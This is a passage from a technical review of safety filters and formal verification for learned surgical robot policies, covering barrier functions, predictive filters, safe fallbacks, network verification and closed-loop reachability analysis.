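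The behavioural barrier may also be too loose to help. Its distance limit of 0.5 combines position and orientation in one number. If positions are in metres, as in the study's path measurements, the barrier allows the tip to move up to half a metre from the nearest demonstration, which is more than the entire length of one of the test paths (0.35 m).

The theorem also assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but the learned model uses steps of 0.1 seconds. If the filter also updates every 0.1 seconds, γ = 10 allows b to fall by 10 × 0.1 × b in one step, which is the entire margin. The researchers tried values of γ from 5 to 25, and in their test on a straight path, the average margin shrank from 9.9 cm at the lowest value to 4.8 cm at the highest. They warn that high values leave too little room to correct for delay or model error.

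The margin would be easier to defend if developers set it using new runs with the filter switched on, covering the policies the robot will use and the tissue conditions it will work in. They could then state how likely the error is to exceed the margin in similar runs, which is a weaker claim than the theorem but one that an assessor could check.

### Looking several steps ahead

A CBF checks the current rate of change, whereas a predictive filter simulates several steps ahead. The filter searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies the constraints and stays close to what the policy proposed. The robot carries out only the first action, and the filter then repeats the search from the new state. This can catch a movement that looks harmless now but would later leave the instrument with no safe action. However, it requires more computation than a CBF and relies more on the model.

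*Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to steering a guidewire. An RL policy uses the image to propose how fast to push and turn the wire. A predictive filter then limits both speeds, the amount of turning for each millimetre of advance, and the tip's distance from the vessel's centreline. Changing a limit for another patient or device does not require retraining the policy.

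In 50 simulated attempts at each of three arteries, the combined system succeeded in 96–98%, compared with 90–94% for the same RL algorithm alone. In a silicone model of blood vessels, it reached the target in 18 of 20 trials, with no recorded boundary violations. The system worked best with a filter weight of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.5, success fell from 70% to 40% because the filter suppressed the policy's choice of route.

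It is unclear how much the filter contributed to the safety record. Chen and colleagues write that the filter has little corrective influence at weights below 0.2, but they chose a weight in that range. They report no silicone-model trials without the filter. They also describe a penalty for approaching the wall during training, although they later write that the reward does not enforce the wall limit. The policy may therefore have learned some of the caution they credit to the filter.

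The boundary measure is also incomplete. The filter tracks the tip in a two-dimensional image, so the tip can appear centred while pressing on the front or back wall of the vessel. The rest of the wire can also push against the outside of a bend without moving the tip off the centreline. The model omits the flexibility of the vessel wall, and the results don't include contact forces. Zero violations in 20 trials therefore means only that the tip stayed within the boundary in the image, and the wire could still have pressed hard on the vessel wall.

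### When stopping is not safe

All these filters need at least one permitted action in every state they allow. The haptic shared control study calls this the feasibility assumption. Standing still is usually a permitted action for an instrument moving through empty space, but it may not be for a gripper holding tissue.

Suppose a gripper holds a tissue flap with a stiffness of 200 N/m at a tension of 0.7 N, and the tension limit is 1 N. The filter detects a problem and freezes the arm. If breathing then moves the organ 3 mm away from the gripper, the tension rises by 0.6 N to 1.3 N, above the limit. The frozen jaws also keep squeezing, which can cut off the blood supply. Opening the jaws ends the tension at once, but the flap springs back, perhaps onto a blade or over the surgical site. If the jaws were pressing a bleeding vessel shut, the bleeding starts again.

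A safer fallback is to keep hold of the tissue and yield to its pull, so that the tension falls gradually to a light holding force. For this action to be available at all times, the arm must be able to move at least as fast as the tissue. The filter must also leave enough margin for the tension that builds up before the arm responds:

F ≤ F_max − k·v_tissue·T

Here v_tissue is the tissue's highest speed and T is the delay. For a speed of 20 mm/s, a delay of 50 ms and a stiffness of 200 N/m, the margin is 0.2 N, so the filter has to hold the tension below 0.8 N throughout the retraction. At 500 N/m the margin is 0.5 N. The arm also needs room to relieve the tension. If that takes 3 mm of movement and an artery's no-go zone begins 2 mm away in that direction, no safe action exists. The filter should therefore stop the gripper from lifting the flap into that position.

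A predictive filter can enforce this by accepting only plans that end in a state where the fallback works. In *LS3*, Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) learned a set of such states from experience. Their robot treats a state as safe if it has previously completed the task from there, since it can stay safe by repeating what it did. A neural network extends this set to new camera images, and every plan must end in a state that the network classifies as safe. The method worked on a physical cable-routing task, but Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the recorded states with a learned approximation gives up the theoretical guarantees. In surgery, tissue that looks similar on camera may also be attached differently, so the robot may not be able to repeat a past success in the next patient.

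Zhang and colleagues describe energy tanks, which track and cap the energy a robot puts into its surroundings. The cap can restrain a controller that a delay has made unstable, but it does not prevent stretched tissue from releasing energy it has already stored. A flap with a stiffness of 200 N/m that the gripper has stretched by 5 mm stores ½kx² = 0.0025 joules, which it releases when the jaws open, even if the robot adds no energy.

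Handing control to the surgeon is the most common proposal for situations that a policy cannot manage. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of an imitation policy to insert a needle. When the copies disagree strongly, the system treats the situation as unfamiliar and is designed to return control to the surgeon. In one simulated test, the needle fell at step 8 and the system detected this at step 30. The researchers recorded the system's warnings but let the policy continue, so they did not test the handover.

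Empleo and colleagues also designed a control barrier function (CBF) as a second safeguard. It keeps the needle inside an ellipsoid around the wound to prevent a violent pull from tearing the tissue. The simulator could not run the CBF live, so they applied it afterwards to a recorded needle path. The corrected path stayed inside the ellipsoid, but the test did not simulate how tissue would respond to it. Staying inside the ellipsoid also does not rule out tearing, because a stitch can cut through weak tissue well within it. If a robot is holding tissue when such a warning comes, it needs the yielding fallback until the surgeon has looked up, understood the situation and taken the controls.

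## Proving properties of the trained network

A safety filter checks actions one at a time while the robot works. Engineers can also examine the policy before the operation, because the network is a fixed mathematical function once training ends. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range at once, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. If the proof succeeds, no input in that range makes the policy choose the forbidden action. If it fails, the verification program can often produce a counterexample, a specific input that makes the policy choose that action.

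### Writing a rule as a range of inputs

In network verification, a safety property consists of a range for each input and a condition on the output. Suppose a retraction policy receives the position of the instrument's tip, scaled so that each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and the spinal column lies at the low end of x. The rule "close to the spine, do not move towards it" becomes

x ∈ [0, 0.05], y ∈ [0, 1], z ∈ [0, 1] ⇒ action ≠ "move towards lower x"

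The rule applies at every height and depth because y and z span their full ranges. The engineer has to choose the 0.05 limit on x, and the proof does not cover a tip at x = 0.051.

Networks of this kind compute a score for each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. The property holds if, at every input in the range, some other action scores higher than the forbidden one. If the robot instead picks actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, this proof does not rule out the forbidden action.

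### Passing intervals through the layers

A verification program cannot try every input in a range, so it calculates with the ranges themselves. Each layer of a typical network takes weighted sums of its inputs and then replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. Take the sum z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, where both inputs lie in [0, 1]. Its maximum is 3, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and its minimum is −2, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. So z lies in [−2, 3], and after the ReLU the result lies in [0, 3]. The program passes this interval to the next layer and continues until it has an interval for every action's score. If the upper bound on the forbidden action's score is below the lower bound on another action's score, the property holds throughout the range.

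These intervals contain every score the network can produce, but they can also contain scores it cannot produce. A network with one input x is enough to show this:

h = max(0, x), y₁ = h, y₂ = h − 0.1

Let y₂ be the score of the forbidden action. It is always 0.1 lower than y₁, so the property is true. But for x in [0, 1], the program computes the intervals [0, 1] for h, [0, 1] for y₁ and [−0.1, 0.9] for y₂. The two output intervals overlap, so comparing them cannot prove the property. They allow y₁ to be 0 while y₂ is 0.9, which would require h to be 0 and 1 at the same time.

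The remedy is to split the input range and treat each piece separately. On a piece from a to a + w, y₁ is at least a and y₂ is at most a + w − 0.1, so the comparison succeeds once the width w is below 0.1. Repeated halving gets there with sixteen pieces:

| Number of pieces | Width | y₁ on the first piece | y₂ on the first piece | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [0, 1] | [−0.1, 0.9] | No |
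| 8 | 0.125 | [0, 0.125] | [−0.1, 0.025] | No |
| 16 | 0.0625 | [0, 0.0625] | [−0.1, −0.0375] | Yes |

Checking sixteen pieces is trivial for one input, but the same grid has 16⁷ cells, or about 268 million, over seven inputs and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ over sixteen. Practical programs split only the pieces that remain undecided, which usually saves most of this work. However, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

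A program can also reduce the splitting by keeping y₁ and y₂ as formulas in h. It can then subtract one from the other, get exactly 0.1, and finish without splitting at all. The leading tools work in roughly this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best performers carry linear formulas through the network on graphics processors and split only where those formulas are too loose.

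### The violation rate

A yes-or-no answer is a crude way to compare policies, because one with a single bad input fails just as one that is wrong almost everywhere does. Splitting allows a finer measure. On some pieces the forbidden action scores higher than all the others throughout, so every input there breaks the property. Adding up the sizes of these pieces gives the violation rate:

violation rate = volume of violating inputs / volume of the property's whole input range

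Some pieces contain both safe and violating inputs no matter how finely the program splits them. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ProVe, a tool that overestimates the unsafe region and reports its relative size. The reported size may therefore be too large, but not too small.

### Retracting fat from a kidney

Pore and colleagues applied this method to surgery in 2021. In their simulated operation, a robot approaches a kidney tumour, grasps the fat covering it and lifts the fat aside. The policy receives seven continuous inputs: three coordinates for the tip, three for its current target, and the distance between them. An eighth input indicates whether the gripper is open or closed. At each step the tip moves 0.5 mm forwards or backwards along each axis, or stays where it is.

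The reward depends on the distance to the target, and training subtracts 1 whenever the tip leaves a permitted workspace or the robot's arm touches an organ. Pore and colleagues report that the distance reward ranges from −1 to 0 over the whole task, so the distance reward from a single step cannot offset the penalty. They used the same algorithm to train one policy with the penalty and one without. Each needed about 800 rounds of 2,000 steps to learn the task.

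They then verified 11 properties, each a limit on movement in one direction during the approach or the retraction. The approach has only five because nothing lies in the sixth direction. The table gives the violation rates:

| Phase and limit | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x (towards the spinal column) | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Approach, upper x | 0% | 7.6% |
| Approach, lower y | 0% | 0% |
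| Approach, lower z | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Approach, upper z | 0% | 29.8% |
| Retraction, lower x | 0% | 11.3% |
| Retraction, upper x | 0% | 20.7% |
| Retraction, lower y | 0% | 75.0% |
| Retraction, upper y | 0% | 0% |
| Retraction, lower z | 0% | 0% |
| Retraction, upper z | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 3.07% | 27.02% |

The penalty helped and barely reduced performance. From 25 starting positions, the camera saw an average of 41% of the tumour's surface with the penalty and 42% without it.

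The mean of 3.07% is a poor summary of the danger. It gives the limit that protects the spinal column the same weight as ten others, nine of which the policy never broke. It also depends on how many easy properties the engineer includes. Two of the 11 had a violation rate of zero for every policy in the study, even the one trained without a penalty. Excluding them raises the mean to 3.8% for the same policy. Pore and colleagues suggest weighting the properties because some matter more than others. An assessor should judge the spinal limit by its own rate, 24.4%. By the ordinary yes-or-no standard, the penalised policy passed nine properties and failed two.

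The study also trained policies with penalties for only some of the limits. One policy was penalized for violating three limits in the approach, and its violation rate on those three was zero. Its violation rate on the upper z limit, which carried no penalty, was 100%, compared with 29.8% for the policy trained without penalties. Pore and colleagues suggest that a policy may compensate for one restriction by breaking another, though they did not establish the cause. If they are right, leaving a hazard out of the penalties can make it worse.

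The 11 properties leave out the main hazard of retraction, which is injury to soft tissue. They require the instrument to stay away from hard structures such as the ribs and spinal column, but contact with soft tissue near the tumour was deliberately excluded. No property limits how hard the gripper pulls on the fat or rules out the fat tearing the surface of the kidney. Even a violation rate of zero on all 11 would not have shown whether the network avoids those injuries.

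### Why a share of volume is not a probability

Pore and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of breaking a property. That would be true if the robot met every input in the range equally often. In use, the probability at a given step is

P(violation) = ∫ p(s) ds, taken over the violating inputs

where p(s) describes how often the robot meets input s. Suppose the violating region fills 1% of the range, but the robot passes through it on 30% of its steps. The violation rate is then 1% and the probability is 30%. The reverse is equally possible, with a region that fills a quarter of the range and that the robot never enters.

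The retraction policy appears to be closer to the reverse case. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, it rarely encountered inputs that cause a violation. The inputs it encountered lay near a line, with the distance to the target changing in step with the tip's height. Most violating inputs lay away from that line, at low heights and large distances.

Part of the reason is that the first six inputs already determine the seventh, the distance between the tip and the target. A verification range that varies all seven independently includes cases in which the tip is at the target but the distance input is large. Only a faulty sensor or program could produce such an input. The consistent inputs form a surface with no volume inside the seven-dimensional range, so in principle the policy could choose wrongly at every one of them and still have a violation rate close to zero.

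A better property would specify how the distance depends on the positions. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-LIB 2.0, a property-specification language released in 2026, can express such nonlinear relations. The resulting rate would still be a share of volume, but that volume would no longer consist almost entirely of impossible inputs.

Even if the probability of violation were accurate, it would not measure the probability of harm. In this study, the policy violates a property when it chooses a 0.5 mm step in a forbidden direction. The instrument may need many such steps to reach the bone, and the policy may turn back after the first one. A permitted step can also tear tissue that no property covers.

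### Steering a capsule through the colon

In colonoscopy, the doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, and the main mechanical danger is perforating the bowel wall. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained policies to steer a simulated camera capsule 36 mm long and 14 mm wide. Older controllers steer towards the darkest part of the image, which is usually the deepest. At a sharp bend, this can steer the capsule into the inner wall.

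Corsi and colleagues designed the policy's inputs with verification in mind. They divided each image into a 4×4 grid and gave the network only the average brightness of each square, from 0 to 1, so it has 16 inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Its five possible actions are to turn up, down, left or right, or to go straight on. The capsule moves forward at 3 mm per second whichever action the policy chooses, so the policy cannot stop it.

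The reward was 10 for reaching the end of the colon, with small deductions for the remaining distance and for touching the wall. For the constrained policies, a separate cost added 1 for every time step in contact with the wall. The Lagrangian method kept the average total cost below 500, a limit Corsi and colleagues chose to balance safety against the reward. Contact is unavoidable in a tube as narrow as the colon, but this cost does not measure the force of that contact.

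The verified properties concern brightness instead of contact. A wall close to the lamp reflects a lot of light, so a bright edge of the image suggests that the wall is near on that side. The property for the upper edge is

top row in [0.8, 1], other squares in [0, 0.6] ⇒ action ≠ "up"

The other three apply the same rule to the lower, left and right edges. They rule out turning towards the bright side and allow the other four actions.

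Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 policies from different random starting points on the hardest of four model colons. They kept the best 300 according to how often each reached the end in 100 consecutive trials and how rarely it hit the wall. A tool called VeriNet then checked 300 policies from each training method:

| Result, out of 300 policies | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the "up" property | 300 | 221 |
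| Broke the "down" property | 246 | 198 |
| Broke the "left" property | 80 | 53 |
| Broke the "right" property | 167 | 161 |
| Passed all four | 0 | 3 |

All of these policies had already been successful by ordinary standards, and both training methods produced policies that reached the end of all four colons every time. Verification found faults that the success rate did not reveal. In one unconstrained policy, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18 switched the action from safe to unsafe. Corsi and colleagues also marked where another unconstrained policy broke the properties inside a model colon. Many of these places were at sharp bends, where a wrong turn is most dangerous.

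The difference between 3 and 0 fully safe policies is weak evidence for constrained training, because if both methods produced such policies at the same rate, all three would come from the same method about a quarter of the time. The results for individual properties are stronger evidence, especially the fall from 300 to 221 for "up". But 99% of the constrained policies failed at least one property, so training under a contact budget did not remove the need to check each network.

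Selecting the three policies that passed verification is sound, because a proof holds no matter how many other policies were rejected. If an engineer instead tested 300 policies on a few random images each, some would pass by luck, and the best test result would overstate that policy's safety. The proofs cover only the four properties.

### What the colonoscopy proof leaves out

The stated ranges leave out brightness values between 0.6 and 0.8, so an image with even one square at 0.7 falls outside all four properties. Real images shade gradually from bright to dark, so such values must be common.

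The properties also omit brighter and more dangerous views. If the wall fills the top half of the image, the second row is also bright and the "up" property no longer applies. If the capsule faces the wall squarely, all 16 squares are bright and none of the four properties applies, even though going straight on is most likely to perforate the bowel in this view. Engineers could add properties to cover this case, but they would first have to decide what the capsule should do, since every available action moves it forward.

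The proof concerns the network and does not establish that brightness means a nearby wall. Blood, stool or a pool of fluid can change the brightness without changing the distance. Corsi and colleagues criticise the older controllers because lighting and tissue shape make the darkest point unreliable, but their own properties depend on the same brightness values. All of the evidence in the 2023 study came from simulation, and they planned to test different lighting, fluids, polyps and colon movement, as well as a physical robot.

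An assessor would therefore need two pieces of evidence. The first is a proof, which verification can supply, that the policy does not turn towards a bright edge within the stated ranges. The second is a measurement, across many patients and cameras, of how often a wall within, say, 5 mm produces an image in those ranges. If that happened in only 60% of close approaches, the proof would not cover the other 40%.

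### Counting unsafe inputs

Most policies fail at least one property, so engineers often need to know the violation rate, which is the share of inputs that violate the property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) formally defines this rate and gives an exact algorithm for computing it. For each piece of the input range, a verification program looks for one violating input and one safe input. If it proves that either kind is absent, that piece needs no more checking. If it finds both, the algorithm halves the piece and checks each half the same way.

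Marzari and colleagues proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems of its type. Even for small networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took more than three hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

They therefore developed an approximate method. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the range so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly, then doubles the count once for each cut. Each violating input has a one-half chance of being kept at each cut, so the estimate is right on average, even if the cuts are uneven.

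A single run can still be far too high. To get a reliable lower limit, the method divides each estimate by 2^β, so that its average is the true rate divided by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with a probability of at most 1/c. Each estimate is therefore above the true rate with a probability of at most 2^(−β). The method takes the smallest of t independent estimates, which is too high only if all of them are:

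P(lower limit is too high) ≤ 2^(−βt)

With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

The approximation took about two hours for networks with five inputs and five hours for one with ten. For one network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, it placed the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. If such intervals do not overlap, an engineer could use them to rank policies that all fail a property. But the violation rate is a share of the input volume. Marzari and colleagues interpret it as the probability of a violation when inputs are drawn uniformly from the range, and the inputs from a real operation are not uniform.

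### Using violation estimates in training

Verification normally comes after training, when the only options for a failed policy are to discard it or retrain it. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) used it during training instead. When a wheeled robot came close to an obstacle, the algorithm estimated the violation rate, which is the share of the surrounding input range that would make the policy drive towards the obstacle, and applied it as a penalty. The policy could then learn from a whole region of bad choices without colliding in each part of it.

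Exact verification is too slow to use during training, which needs the violation rate repeatedly. ProVe took an average of 2 minutes 37 seconds per property. Marchesini and colleagues instead ran the network on 100 random inputs from the input range and counted the violations, which took about 0.05 seconds. The violation rate averaged 76.00% with sampling and 76.53% with ProVe.

In a test arena not used in training, the policy trained with this penalty averaged 7.7 goals and 17.9 collisions, compared with 6.4 goals and 25.5 collisions for one trained with an ordinary collision penalty. A Lagrangian policy had about as few collisions (18.2) but reached only 2.5 goals.

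Sampling measures large violating regions accurately but often misses small ones. If 0.1% of the range is unsafe, 100 random inputs will all miss it about 90% of the time. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate gives no formal guarantee, and they ran ProVe on the finished policies. Surgical developers who adopt the method would need to do the same, since a rare error beside an artery may matter more than frequent errors elsewhere.

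Engineers may also fail to think of every property in advance. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes collecting properties during training, each covering the area around an unsafe state. This could catch an overlooked collision in a surgical simulator, but not an injury that the simulator does not model.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

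Verification has improved a great deal since the two surgical studies. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, three tools solved all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks within a limit of about two minutes per query, though some of these queries originally took days. The networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so they are comparable in size to a policy that works from positions or from a 4×4 grid. An engineer can reasonably expect a definite answer for a new policy of that size.

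Image networks are harder to verify. On one set of networks with 3,072 inputs and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool solved 80% of the queries. On a set chosen for its difficulty, the best tool solved 63%. The competition also includes a network with 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters. Its vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism common in current AI models, have only about 70,000 parameters. The organisers of that set made them shallow and narrow enough to verify.

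The queries are also much narrower than a surgical rule. Most image queries consider small changes to one picture, such as changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness scale, but the colonoscopy properties let most squares vary over 60% of that scale. One robotics set considers camera movements on the order of 0.01 mm, while breathing can move an organ more than a thousand times as far. Proving that a policy's action remains acceptable when one picture of a liver changes slightly doesn't show that the policy is safe for every picture of a liver.

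Verification tools can be wrong. The competition organisers recorded 94 incorrect results, or violations reported without a valid counterexample, for the tool that finished fourth, and one for the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Rounding can also cause errors, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with finite precision. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that another program can check. For a surgical robot, an assessor could at least require two unrelated tools to agree.

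### Can anyone verify the image-based policies of 2025 and 2026?

Some current surgical policies are far larger than the 138-million-parameter network in the 2026 competition. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four policies that pick up a suture thread for a surgeon. The policies have about 52 million, 263 million, 450 million and 3.5 billion parameters, and each receives images from two colour cameras. The largest is about 50,000 times the size of the competition's vision transformers. These policies learned by imitation, but verification depends on a network's size and structure, not on how it learned.

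*EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) presents a policy that steers an endoscope using a written instruction and several images, including the first view, a recent one and the current one. The policy produces a sequence of movements by refining random noise. Writing a property for it would be more complicated than for the 2023 colonoscopy policy, which needed 16 brightness ranges. The property would need to specify a range for every pixel of every image, the permitted wordings of the instruction and all possible values of the noise.

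Writing the property may be harder than proving it. "The wall is near" has no simple description in terms of pixels. If the brightness range for each pixel were wide enough to include every image of a nearby wall, the ranges would also include random static, for which the policy's action is irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues relied on trials in which each of the four policies made 20 attempts on a silicone model under each set of conditions. With full training data, the policies succeeded in 50–75% of attempts. Trials of this size are useful for comparing policies but cannot establish safety, because even 20 successes in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

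*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that established tools for controllers with a few inputs cannot be applied directly to camera images. The most promising way around this is to replace the camera with a second network that generates the image from a few physical quantities, so that the verifier can work with ranges for those quantities. The paper uses such a substitute for a simulated car and three simple control tasks.

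In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) took this further with a car that has to brake before an obstacle. The car's state consists of its distance from the obstacle and its speed. The image is 32×32 pixels, and extra inputs to the substitute camera represent conditions such as lighting. They divided the possible starting states into 10,000 cells. With an existing greyscale substitute camera, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With colour images and their own substitute, they had resolved just over 80% of the cells after 550 hours, and most of the remainder had not yet been analysed.

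The colour result used a convolutional network, an older and simpler design, to estimate distance from the image. Attention networks are much harder to verify. In about 10 hours of computing, the method verified 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with a larger attention network of 1.73 million parameters. But the larger attention network was the most accurate, with less than half the error of the other two. A developer may therefore have to choose between the network that estimates distance best and the one that is easiest to verify.

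The guarantee applies to the substitute camera, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal result connects the substitute to the camera it replaces. Their training and test images came from a simulator.

No current method can verify an entire surgical policy with hundreds of millions of parameters against a rule such as "never push towards a nearby wall". Developers who want a proof can still give a small network a few measured quantities, as in the colonoscopy study, though this discards most of the image. The substitute camera may eventually allow more detail, but surgery is much harder than the braking case, where two numbers were enough to describe the car. To draw a flap of fat as a gripper lifts it, the substitute would need the flap's shape, its hidden attachments, the blood on its surface and the position of every instrument in view. Each of these adds inputs whose ranges the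 verifier has to split.

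## Verifying the robot and the tissue together

A network proof covers one decision at a time, but injury usually builds up over many decisions and also depends on the motors, the sensors and the tissue. For example, a policy might press a tool against an organ to hold it aside. At each step, it moves the tool 1 mm deeper for every newton the force reading is below 0.8 N, and withdraws it 1 mm for every newton the reading is above 0.8 N. A verification program would easily prove that this policy never presses deeper when the reading is 0.8 N or more.

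Now let each reading arrive two steps late, and let the tissue have a stiffness of 500 N/m, so that every millimetre adds 0.5 N:

| Step | Reading the policy receives (N) | Movement (mm) | Force afterwards (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

When the reading is late and the tissue is stiff, the force reaches 1.4 N, above the 1 N limit, although the policy satisfies the proved property at every step. With the same delay in softer tissue (200 N/m), the force peaks at 0.83 N. Without the delay, it never exceeds 0.8 N in either tissue. Only the delay and the stiff tissue together push the force over the limit, so an engineer who checked each part separately would miss the fault. The properties that Pore and colleagues verified for kidney retraction do not rule out this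 fault either, because they govern only the direction of single steps.

### The closed-loop question

Engineers call the policy, robot, sensors and tissue acting on one another a closed loop. A safety property for the whole loop has this form:

for every s₀ in S₀, every k in [k_min, k_max] and every t from 0 to T: F_t ≤ F_max

S₀ is a set of starting states, such as every tool position within 2 mm of the tissue surface. The stiffness k may take any value in its range, and T is the length of the task. If the property holds, the force never exceeds the limit before time T for any starting state in S₀ and any stiffness in the range.

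The proof does not cover a patient whose tissue is stiffer than k_max, or a cough that moves the organ in a way the model leaves out. The ranges therefore have to be justified with measurements from patients.

### Reachability analysis on a spring

Reachability analysis checks the closed-loop system by calculating, for each step up to T, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If no set contains a state where the force exceeds the limit, the property holds.

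The pressing policy without the delay is simple enough to work through by hand. Let κ be the force that 1 mm of movement adds, which lies between 0.2 and 0.5 N for stiffnesses of 200 to 500 N/m. The force after the next step is

F′ = F + κ(0.8 − F)

The force starts at 0, so after one step it is 0.8κ, which lies between 0.16 and 0.40 N. For the second step, the program first works out the shortfall 0.8 − F, which lies between 0.40 and 0.64 N. It multiplies this by κ to get an increase of 0.08 to 0.32 N, and adds the increase to the force. The result is a range of 0.24 to 0.72 N. Two more steps give the following:

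| Step | Range from the simple calculation (N) | Forces that can occur (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 0.72 | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.26 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.16 to 1.27 | 0.47 to 0.75 |

At step 4, the calculated force range exceeds 1 N, so the proof fails even though the real force never exceeds 0.8 N. The overestimate errs on the side of safety, but it makes the result useless.

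The range grows because the program treats the force and the shortfall as if they varied independently. At step 3 it adds an increase of 0.28 N to a force of 0.72 N. That increase applies only at a force of 0.24 N, since a force of 0.72 N leaves a shortfall of only 0.08 N. Interval propagation through a network also ignores such dependencies, but in a closed loop each step starts from the inflated range of the previous step, so the excess keeps growing.

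Splitting the stiffness range helps less than one might hope. With three equal pieces, the range for the stiffest piece still passes 1 N at step 5. Rearranging the formula works much better:

F′ = (1 − κ)F + 0.8κ

This is a weighted average of F and 0.8, so it cannot exceed 0.8 if F does not, which proves the property for any length of time. Reachability programs may not find such a rearrangement, so many of them store sets as zonotopes, which preserve some of the relationships between quantities. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. After step 2, the force would be 0.48 + 0.24β and the shortfall 0.32 − 0.24β, where β is one of these unknowns. The β terms cancel when the two are added, so the program can calculate that the sum is always 0.8.

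Some widening reflects forces that can actually occur, so better mathematics cannot remove it. Suppose breathing can push the tissue up to 0.2 mm towards the tool at every step. The policy withdraws the tool that fast only when the force is 0.2 N above its target, so the force can approach 1 N. With 0.4 mm per step, the bound is 1.2 N. The engineer then has to lower the target force or make the robot react faster.

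Contact adds another difficulty, because the equations change when the tool touches the surface. A *hybrid automaton* describes such a system as a set of modes, each with its own equations of motion, and rules for switching between them. If the position of the surface is uncertain, part of the reachable set is at some moments in the free mode and part in the contact mode, and the program has to follow both. Slipping and sticking add more modes. Zhang and colleagues suggest certificates that account for the current mode.

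A learned policy replaces the simple rule with a network. At every step, the program has to pass the whole range of observations through the network to get a range of actions. A one-minute task at 20 steps per second needs 1,200 such passes, and each pass can loosen the resulting bounds.

### A proof that found a fault

The most complete closed-loop proof for a surgical robot involves no learning. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) analysed a robot for operations at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool, and the robot converts the surgeon's push into the tool's velocity. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a safe volume bounded by planes. The tool moves freely in the middle of the volume, meets growing resistance within a distance D of a plane, and should stop at the plane.

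The controller slowed only the part of the movement that pointed at the plane:

v′ = v − (1 − d/D)(v·n)n

Here v is the velocity the surgeon's push would produce, d is the distance to the plane, and n is the unit vector pointing to the safe side. At d = D the rule changes nothing, and at d = 0 it removes all movement into the plane. With several planes, the controller applied the rule to each in turn. The designers noticed an irregularity at acute angles but did not know whether it mattered in practice.

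Kouskoulas and colleagues modeled the controller and the tool's motion together in a logic for hybrid systems. They set out to prove that a tool that starts on the safe side of every plane stays there, however the surgeon pushes. They first assumed an instant response from the controller and proved that a two-dimensional version with one plane was safe. The real controller, however, could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond. A tool moving at 100 mm/s covers 1.8 mm in that time and could cross a narrow slow zone before the controller reacts. They therefore redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path up to the next decision and slow the tool in advance.

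The predictive version was safe for one plane, but the attempt to prove it safe for several planes failed and produced a counterexample. For example, a tool might slide at 10 mm/s along a flat floor into a corner where an overhanging wall meets the floor at 60°. At the wall, the rule removes the 8.7 mm/s that points into it. The remaining 5 mm/s runs parallel to the wall, which takes the tool down through the floor at 4.3 mm/s. If the controller has already applied the rule to the floor, nothing stops the tool. Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, give a simpler account of the method for a single boundary. A correct proof for a single boundary can still miss this fault, which takes at least two planes to occur.

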